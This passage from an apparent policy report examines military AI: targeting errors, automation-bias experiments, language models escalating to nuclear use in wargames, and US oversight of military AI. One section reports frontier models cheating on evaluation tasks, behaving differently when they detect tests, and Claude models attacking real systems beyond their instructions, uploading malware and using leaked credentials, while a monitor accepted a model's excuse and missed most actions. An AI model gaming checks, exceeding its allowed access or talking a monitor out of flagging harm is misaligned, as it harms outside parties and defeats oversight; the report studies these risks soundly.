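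Mistakes of this kind also happened before AI. O'Connor compares Minab with the cruiser USS *Vincennes*'s 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner, which killed 290 people. Investigators blamed overwhelmed crew members. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that merely copies existing military tasks can make that error happen faster. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

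### What the cases share

In several of these cases, someone already knew about the weakness. Exercises had shown that Patriot had trouble identifying friendly aircraft, an analyst had noticed the school, and Israeli officers reportedly knew Lavender's error rate. Another month of ordinary testing would therefore have added little. The Army's warning about its network had a better result because it reached people who could still change a prototype and did not have to use it in a war that day.

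Problems also tended to appear where one organisation's work met another's. The drone boats' onboard systems and autonomy software came from different suppliers, and two offices managed one Switchblade. At Minab, the correct information was in one database while targeting staff used another. Testing each part separately is cheaper and quicker, which appeals to a force in a hurry, but it can't reveal faults in how the parts work together.

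The systems that appear to have succeeded had narrow jobs and designs that had already been tried in war. Crews using the LUCAS drone did not need software to decide who was a civilian, so its success is a poor argument for giving targeting staff new software within 30 days.

Speed explains less than either side might expect. THAAD's managers and the makers of LUCAS both rushed, but THAAD lost years while LUCAS apparently succeeded. THAAD had the much harder task of hitting a ballistic missile with another missile, and it had no proven design to copy. A programme manager could therefore decide how much to test partly by asking how much of the design is new.

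### Failures and successes that nobody reports

These cases are the ones that became public, so they may not be typical. Reporters are more likely to cover an accident with dramatic video than a sensor that works. Suppliers announce successful demonstrations and seldom publicise poor ones. A Ukrainian drone's failure may go unreported because units simply stop ordering it.

Uneven reporting can make equally reliable programmes look very different. Suppose 50 systems are fielded quickly and 50 slowly, and ten of each fail. If reporters discover eight of the failures in the fast group, because critics are watching those programmes, but only three in the slow group, the quickly fielded systems will seem almost three times as likely to fail. Suppliers could create the opposite impression by advertising 30 successes from the fast group and saying nothing about the other 20 systems.

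Targeting failures may stay hidden for years. In 2019, during the American raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the men inside as farm workers returning home from an olive press. Two of them died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that he was a civilian casualty, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the strike became known only years later, so a record compiled in 2020 would have counted the raid as a success and omitted the software's role in these deaths.

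Near misses are even easier to overlook. Torpey mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot generated a fabricated claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and American forces nearly boarded the ship. If someone had noticed the mistake a few hours earlier, the incident might never have been reported.

Secrecy hides good results as well. If Maven has stopped commanders from striking hospitals, the evidence is probably classified, and reporters have no wreckage to examine when a strike doesn't happen. Researchers could make a fair comparison by following every system that a force fielded in a given year, including the ones that caused no trouble. For military AI, they would also need to know which strikes used it, and the Pentagon doesn't publish that.

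## How operators and language models perform in experiments

Armed forces often answer worries about targeting errors by pointing out that a person approves each target. That safeguard works only if the person notices the machine's errors. At Minab, some staff reportedly expected the software to check for them. Experiments on automation bias measure how often people give up a correct answer because a machine gives a different one. Researchers also study the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

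### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from features such as the shape of its tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these ten rounds, a teammate then gave an opinion, and the participant could switch answers. The researchers told participants that the teammate was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right about half the time.

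People with a middling background in AI were the most likely to switch when an algorithm advised them. They did so 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a one-day introduction to AI could leave an operator more trusting of algorithms than no course would. But the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not test the effect of training. The 16% figure also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

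A bigger weakness of the public sample is that participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right (53%), barely better than chance. A trained aircraft spotter may lose a lot of accuracy by taking advice, whereas someone who is guessing loses none. Horowitz and Kahn defend their sample on the grounds that fairly junior personnel do this sort of work and have no obvious reason to behave differently from the public, but no force would give the job to people with such low accuracy.

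### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, the cadets did much better. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, cadets switched to the algorithm's wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the young civilians.

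Military education may explain the gap, but the study can't show that it does. The cadets were all at one American academy in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets were also far better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with the civilians' 52%. The adjustment should remove much of the effect of that advantage, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

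Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a teammate described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing. The young civilians treated the two alike. The cadets' behavior supports the argument that test results help users decide how much to trust a system. However, the "extensively tested" teammate was wrong just as often as the other one, so the cadets were responding to a description that was unrelated to accuracy.

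The study also reports that both groups rejected the algorithm's correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably exaggerates their aversion to the algorithm, because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and no reason to switch. The 702 civilians each did five easy rounds and got advice from an algorithm in about four-ninths of them, or roughly 1,560 rounds in total. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, about twice as many as it should if it included only those in which the algorithm disagreed with the participant.

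Operators in a real headquarters may do worse than the cadets. Participants in the experiment gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven operator usually starts with the software's yellow box on the screen. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people resist bad advice better when they have to verify it independently. They also cite a review that found people make more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An upgrade could therefore reduce the software's errors but make operators less likely to catch those that remain.

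The experiment could not measure what happens when a machine fails to raise an alarm, because the teammate never had to alert anyone. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The participants were students who answered a 12-minute survey for extra course credit. Kahn and colleagues want similar studies of sergeants and mid-career officers, whose habits may differ from the students'.

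### Seconds per target

Even a careful reviewer needs time. The average time available for each decision is:

seconds per decision = 3,600 × number of reviewers ÷ targets per hour

Intelligence officials have set a goal of using Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The table compares that goal with two slower rates, assuming that reviewers work without breaks, do nothing else, and check each target once.

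| Rate | Time with 5 reviewers | Time with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets a day | 7 minutes | 29 minutes | 7 |
| 5,000 targets a day | 86 seconds | 6 minutes | 35 |
| 1,000 targets an hour | 18 seconds | 72 seconds | 167 |

These are the numbers of people on duty at any moment, so a force working in three shifts needs three times as many. If two people have to check each target independently, the same staff have half as much time for each check.

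The 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran left enough time for a real check if the command assigned people to do it, but a cell of 20 would not have enough time at the hourly goal. American targeting doctrine calls for positive identification, an estimate of harm to civilians and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. Nobody can do all of this in 72 seconds, let alone 18. Israel's Lavender reportedly allowed 20 seconds, though Kahn and colleagues think that report is probably wrong.

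If a system makes 1,000 recommendations an hour and 10% are wrong, reviewers who accept 8.3% of the wrong ones, as the cadets did, would approve about 8 bad targets an hour. At the young civilians' rate, they would approve about 18. Both estimates are optimistic, because participants in the experiment had the evidence on the screen, while a real reviewer may see only an outdated record.

### Language models in crisis games

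Language models can also advise commanders, and researchers have tested this by giving the models crises to manage. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early work. In 2024 Rivera and co-authors ran wargames among invented nations. Most models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

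Also in 2024, Lamparth and co-authors compared the responses of language models and human national-security experts to a crisis scenario between the United States and China. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), they concluded that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes to the scenario significantly affected those responses. The models in both studies are long out of date.

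In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and only the side that had the accident was told.

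At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule raised a less extreme choice to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Its win rate against other models rose from zero to 75%. Testing it only in games without a deadline would have made it look much more restrained than it was. Payne notes that each deadline came with a particular scenario, so the scenario may explain some of the change.

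Each model took a side only 14 times, so a single result changes its rate by 7 percentage points. Claude never reached all-out nuclear war, but by the formula used for test flights, a model with a 19% chance of reaching it each time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of avoiding it in 14 independent attempts.

Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and the AI data company Scale AI, asked language models for advice instead of running a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and the researchers varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. The models recommended threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

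GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the contrast with Payne's results must come largely from how the researchers posed the problem. Some of it comes from repetition, since Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2% chance on each turn adds up to 28% over 16 turns. The rest probably comes from competing against an opponent who also escalates, in a game that somebody has to win.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. For 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Engineers can make answers more uniform by lowering the setting that controls randomness, but that would only hide how close the model was to answering differently.

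Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, with matching answers on 72% of escalation prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, but only 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. It is harder to defend that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

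Multiple-choice answers leave out much of what an adviser would say. When the researchers repeated a sample of the escalation prompts and added the option "None of the above", the models chose it 19% of the time, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. Payne's games allowed more freedom, but he calls their scenarios deliberately artificial, and some included a statement to the leader that the opportunity might not come again. Neither study can show how often a model would give dangerous advice to a real staff, who could ask for its reasons, give it more information or ignore its advice.

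### Invented facts and faked successes

A language model with good judgment is still a dangerous adviser if its facts are wrong. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark from April 2025, on which frontier models gave false answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, the models invented answers up to 94% of the time. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but they show how widely error rates can vary between models and tasks. A headquarters would get a more useful figure by testing its current model on questions about its own files.

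Even a low error rate can leave errors in many long documents. If 1% of a model's factual claims were wrong and the errors were independent, about 63% of briefings with 100 claims would contain at least one error.

Language models sometimes make false statements for reasons other than ignorance. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found cheating in at least one in six of frontier models' successes on its hardest tasks. In July 2026 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute reported that every frontier model it tested had cheated or tried to. A commander who asks an AI agent to check a list of targets therefore needs more than the agent's own report that it has checked them.

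### Models that learn the wrong goal

CNAS's *Off Target*, a working paper published in March 2026, distinguishes unreliable models from misaligned ones, which pursue goals their designers didn't intend. Making an unreliable model more capable usually helps. But if a targeting model has learned to look for the wrong things, more capability may only help it find more of them.

A misaligned model can also pass its tests. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to reach a coin that was always at the far right of an obstacle course. The program learned to go right, and it still did so when the researchers moved the coin. CNAS worries that a military system could similarly learn to win engagements without regard for the risk of escalation.

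Models are harder still to test when they can recognise a test. In some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this awareness. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) raises the same concern about questions of war.

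CNAS gives several reasons why the risk may be greater in military use, beginning with distribution shift. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while armed forces need systems that can keep secrets, deceive an enemy and support the use of force, but only with authorisation. The most speculative reason CNAS gives is that stories in training data about military AI turning on its operators could influence how models behave.

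CNAS calls the urgency of American policy on AI adoption appropriate and expects trust, rather than ability, to become the main limit on what armed forces can hand over to AI. It warns officials against simply rejecting models whose written reasoning reveals bad intentions, since developers might respond by training models to hide them. In March CNAS noted that misbehaviour had been worse in experiments than in real use, but disclosures that summer made this less reassuring.

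### When Claude treated the real internet as a test

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target computer in a fictional scenario. The models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work.

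In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly concluded that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to other copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model continued its attack unless the evidence was unambiguous.

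During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because the names matched, a mistake that a targeting officer would find familiar.

The conditions were unusual because the testers had asked the models to attack something and had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide evidence and no aim beyond finishing the task. The company was judging its own product, although METR has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that its models could behave this badly.

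The behaviour is hard to test for. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In the replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic can't say how often they would do the same on a real network.

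Simulated trials provide good evidence only if the system behaves the same way in simulation and in use. A model may behave better when it detects a test, or worse because it treats the scenario as unreal. Payne's games have the same problem, since a model might launch a nuclear weapon because the war is obviously a game. Testers can vary how realistic a simulation looks and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also limit what a model can reach, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

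Anthropic also had an AI monitor review the record of what Mythos 5 did in the incidents. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's explanation that the surroundings were fake. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Human reviewers might make the same mistake if they see a fluent justification beside each proposed target, so it may be safer to show them the evidence first.

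### Human staffs as the comparison

Human staffs also misread evidence and escalate crises, so the error rate of a model or an operator means little without a human rate for comparison. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected that output and shot the aircraft down. More trust in the system might have prevented the shootdown, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system too much.

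People also defer to human advisers. The West Point cadets switched answers 6.5% of the time when an algorithm advised them and 6.1% of the time when a human analyst did. The difference was not statistically significant.

Much less evidence exists on how people would act in the nuclear scenarios. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which no model did in Payne's games. But they were facing a real war, and people playing a game might also be more willing to use nuclear weapons. Payne adds that the record since 1945 includes only crises that ended without nuclear use, so human restraint may be weaker than it looks. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, partly because experts disagree so much that a fair sample would have to be large. Nobody knows whether a group of officers would give the same advice if asked the same question five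 times.

A fair trial would give the same scenarios to officers working alone, officers with a model, and the model by itself. Researchers could reword the questions and ask them again a few weeks later to measure consistency. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, proposes a similar comparison in military exercises, where several units receive identical inputs and commanders compare how they respond.

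Even if a model makes mistakes only as often as human staffs do, headquarters that share it could all fail together, as drones that share software could. Suppose 20 headquarters each have a 5% chance of falling for a particular deception. If they have separate staffs who make their mistakes independently, the chance that all 20 are fooled at once is practically zero, but it rises to 5% if they all use one model that gives every headquarters the same answer.

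## How the United States oversees military AI

When 20 headquarters use the same model, they can't find its flaws by comparing answers, so someone else has to look for them. Several US bodies do this, each with different powers. Senior Pentagon officials can refuse to approve an autonomous weapon. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) can report that a weapon doesn't work. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes AI policy, and Congress passes laws and controls funding. Much military AI, including software that proposes targets, isn't subject to the strictest of these checks.

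### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 sets the most demanding rules, but only for weapons. Testers must show that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or ask an operator for instructions. For example, a drone sent to search a ten-kilometre square for an hour should not chase a vehicle across the boundary. The Pentagon must also provide training, doctrine and a display that trained operators can readily understand, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

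The directive exempts cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines and munitions that an operator steers by hand, along with anything that is not a weapon. That last exemption covers Maven and other decision-support software. The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab flew to a site that people had approved, so a review of the missile under the directive could not have revealed the outdated record.

Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must all agree. Before fielding, the first two must agree again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A working group that includes the CDAO and DOT&E advises them. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an "urgent military need".

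The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review, including ordinary semi-autonomous missiles and human-supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. Patriot belongs to the second group, so the directive would not have required senior review of the system behind the 2003 friendly-fire deaths.

Whether a weapon needs senior review therefore depends largely on how officials classify it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons capable of full autonomy are fielded as semi-autonomous purely as a matter of policy. The directive partly addresses this by exempting a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode designed for autonomous use. But a software update could add such a mode later, and someone would have to recognise that the update required a new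 review.

Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are. The Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies them or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Congress should know more than the public, because the law entitles its defence committees to an annual report on autonomous weapons through 2029 and, since the fiscal 2026 defence act, to notice of every waiver. Even a public count of approvals and refusals would help, though a count with no refusals would be hard to interpret. The review might be a formality, or programme managers might be dropping weak proposals before review.

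### Why there is no "human in the loop" rule

The directive allows fully autonomous weapons and requires only that their design let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders can meet this standard by deciding in advance how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without approving each target. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites the directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive does not require this.

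A US government paper from 2018 explained that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. For example, if 20 missiles approached a ship within a minute, an operator who had to approve each interception would have three seconds for each, so requiring approval could get the crew killed.

The same flexibility is harder to defend for a drone that hunts vehicles over land for two hours, because a column of refugees might enter the area after the commander's decision. The directive applies the same phrase to both cases and sets no minimum level of human judgment, so an official would struggle to reject a weapon for having too little. Its testing rules are more concrete and probably do more to restrain a bad design.

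### An overdue revision

The last revision, in 2023, lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and the working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, though the Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it. The law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so the committees should find out before the public does.

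Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June about the risks of a hurried rewrite. He asked, among other things, whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He also warned that an accident involving an ally's troops or civilians could lead a host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy might therefore try to trick an autonomous weapon into causing such an accident. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, and he had received none when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after sending the letter.

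Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon job included updating the directive in 2022, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the current version was written to accommodate new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Republican Senator Mike Rounds was concerned instead that any AI policy could be out of date within six months. Annual reviews would help with that. When a new version appears, the most important changes will be to the rules on retesting, the list of exempt weapons and the power to waive review.

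### DOT&E after the 2025 cuts

DOT&E has legal powers that the other reviewers lack. The director reports on major programmes before full production and can also designate smaller ones for oversight. This second power is important for AI because software often costs too little to count as a major programme.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. Some accounts put the staff cut at about half and others at 74%, because only the higher figure includes contractors. The order cut government staff from 94 to 46, or by 51%. Hegseth also ended the support of about 80 contractors, so the total including them fell from roughly 174 to 46, or by 74%.

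The higher figure better indicates how much work the office can do, assuming the contractors did similar jobs. Before the cut, the office had almost one person for each of the more than 200 programmes it oversaw. With the same number of programmes, each of the remaining 46 people would have to cover at least four, even if managers and administrators took a full share.

When the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) is short-staffed, it has a reason to remove programmes from its oversight list. Discretionary programmes are the easiest to drop, and new AI software is most likely to be in these. After a programme leaves the list, the military service that wants the system still tests it, but DOT&E no longer approves the test plan or gives Congress an independent assessment.

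The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut funding for its operational testing office, DOT&E, by a further two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Senate Armed Services Committee, however, wanted to make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. With a third of its budget, the office could check only very few weapons or check each one lightly.

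### The CDAO and the October 2026 audit

The CDAO leads Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for safe and trustworthy AI, but the military services and defence agencies carry out most of it. Officials described this approach to GAO as "federated". The CDAO can issue guidance and offer tools, but it does not approve every system a service wants to use.

The CDAO also has to promote the technology it oversees. Its Responsible AI Division was supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring. The two aims are compatible when tests go well, but after a bad result the office has to choose between them. Its position also weakened in August 2025, when it stopped reporting directly to the deputy defence secretary and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering.

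The CDAO's authority had been unclear even before the move. In November 2024 the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that two of the office's founding policy documents were still drafts that June. As a result, other parts of the Pentagon lacked a clear definition of the office's role.

GAO's audit, published on 14 October 2026, is the fullest public account of how this oversight works in practice. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon: the five military services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Each answered questions about a single use of AI between June and August 2025. The results appear in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026):

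| Question about the chosen use of AI | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |

The tenets are six broad aims, including sound governance and trust among users. A system with no requirements matching the tenets may still have passed a demanding accuracy test, because its requirements could cover accuracy without mentioning them. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because if nobody watches a model's outputs, users may not notice when the weather or an update makes the model perform worse.

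GAO cautions that the findings don't represent the whole department. It surveyed ten uses, under 3% of the 378 that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026, and officials thought the true total was higher. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The survey also came before the latest push for speed, Hegseth's January 2026 strategy. GAO updated its case summaries as late as March 2026 but did not repeat the survey.

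The findings about the CDAO's own staff don't depend on the sample. By February 2026 the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, which is very few people to support hundreds of uses of AI. Officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the 2022 plan were unfinished. That count is a crude measure of progress, since one of the first lines of work to be completed was just naming a person in each component to lead the work.

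The Pentagon's council for sharing Responsible AI problems and solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they had difficulties during the gap that collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble getting information about other components' practices while it built its own oversight structure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on GAO's audit. The council has met since then, but without a charter that sets its duties or how often it must meet.

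GAO recommended that the Pentagon write the charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email, though GAO gave no completion date for either. That agreement is weak evidence that the Pentagon will act, since an earlier GAO recommendation, to set a timeline for working out who belongs to the Pentagon's AI workforce, was still open in September 2025. The charter should be easy to write, so hiring will be a better sign of whether the Pentagon intends to change anything, particularly as one of the ten authorised posts was for an AI ethicist.

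### Congress

Congress has more power than any of these offices, but uses it slowly. The defence act for fiscal 2026 provided for a team to evaluate models, a subcommittee on AI governance and a sandbox where users could try out AI in isolation. By August 2026 the Pentagon had not established any of them.

The evaluation team would have been slow even without the delay. The act gave it until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing models and until January 2028 to assess the major ones. Hegseth's strategy calls for new models to be deployable within 30 days of release. If suppliers release a model every four months, they will release about six between the strategy's publication and the deadline for the first assessments.

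In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved much more specific rules as part of its defence bill for fiscal 2027. Liang reports that the rules would write Directive 3000.09's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could not remove it by rewriting the directive. Autonomous weapons would need:

- supervision by operators, with a way to intervene or stop an attack
- a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
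- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

Such records would have been useful after the Minab strike, when investigators had to reconstruct what people and software had each contributed. But the rule is about weapons, so it would help investigators in a similar case only if the final wording covered targeting software. The committee also wanted a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That would help with the problem that only dramatic failures become public, provided units could report their mistakes without being punished.

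The committee's bill largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban. The committee's bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve, although its requirements for supervision and manual control narrow the meaning. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, found important gaps in the protection of civilians.

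The House committee's version required the Pentagon to update its own directive and left it more discretion. The full House passed its bill on 22 July. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to include strong limits.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text for the bill. The House released a version the same day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons were therefore not yet law.

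The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has several sections on testing. They cover deputy directors for DOT&E, the availability of its annual reports, regional test hubs, and "improving" the alternative testing pathway that Congress created a year earlier. Another section would bar trainee pilots from flying the T-7, a new training jet, until testing and corrective actions are complete. Congress could do the same for a targeting system if enough members were worried about it. However, few members have seen how often a targeting model is wrong, whereas the danger that a jet might kill its pilot is familiar.

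### Secrecy and vendors' benchmarks

Most federal agencies must list their uses of AI, but the Pentagon is exempt, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI. The public knows of 378 Pentagon uses only because officials gave auditors that number, and doesn't know how many of them affect decisions to attack someone.

Auditors can have trouble getting information. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) recommended that the Pentagon and GAO agree on procedures for requests that involve highly sensitive material. Secrecy can also hinder the Pentagon's own checks. The Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, according to Bot Mutiny, yet those systems handle much of the work where a mistake could kill people.

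Research and development gets the least outside scrutiny. DOT&E does not run developmental testing, and the first senior review of an autonomous weapon comes only when formal development is about to begin. Engineers may have made the main design choices by then, including what data to train on. Much of this work has to be secret, because an enemy who knew a detector's training data could look for vehicles or weather missing from that data. But secrecy also hides failed experiments from other teams, which may then repeat them.

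Commercial AI adds another layer of confidentiality. The Air Force told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A buyer can still test such a model by giving it problems and scoring the answers, but can't easily find out whether the training data included similar problems. If it did, a high score may reflect little more than memorization.

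Suppliers that choose which benchmarks to report can also make a model look more reliable than it is. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly on average and its maker runs ten different tests of 100 questions each, the best of the ten scores would be about 86% by luck alone. A company that published only that score would be reporting a real result, but the Pentagon would get an error rate of 20% rather than the 14% implied by the score.

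The Pentagon may not use the version of a model the company tested. Hegseth's strategy calls for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military work. Changing a model's safeguards can change how it behaves, so the Pentagon has to test the altered version itself.

The contract determines how far the government can check a supplier's work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) compares agency-directed purchases with vendor-driven ones. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* describes a case from that review in which the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share some of a mapping model's outputs with its partners because it had not secured the rights when it awarded the contract. A military buyer could have a similar problem if it forgot to secure the right to publish test results or share them with another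 service. Buyers have the most leverage before they sign, when the supplier still wants the sale.

### Are internal controls enough?

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, accuses the Pentagon of disclosing very little about military AI. Defenders of the current system reply that the armed forces already control AI through commanders, military lawyers and rules that apply to every weapon. A Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS said that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command".

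The Brennan Center is right about how little the public knows, but that doesn't prove that the controls fail. A lawyer can stop an unlawful strike without the public learning of it. American forces also review new weapons for legality before acquiring them, and commanders can face discipline for breaking the law of war.

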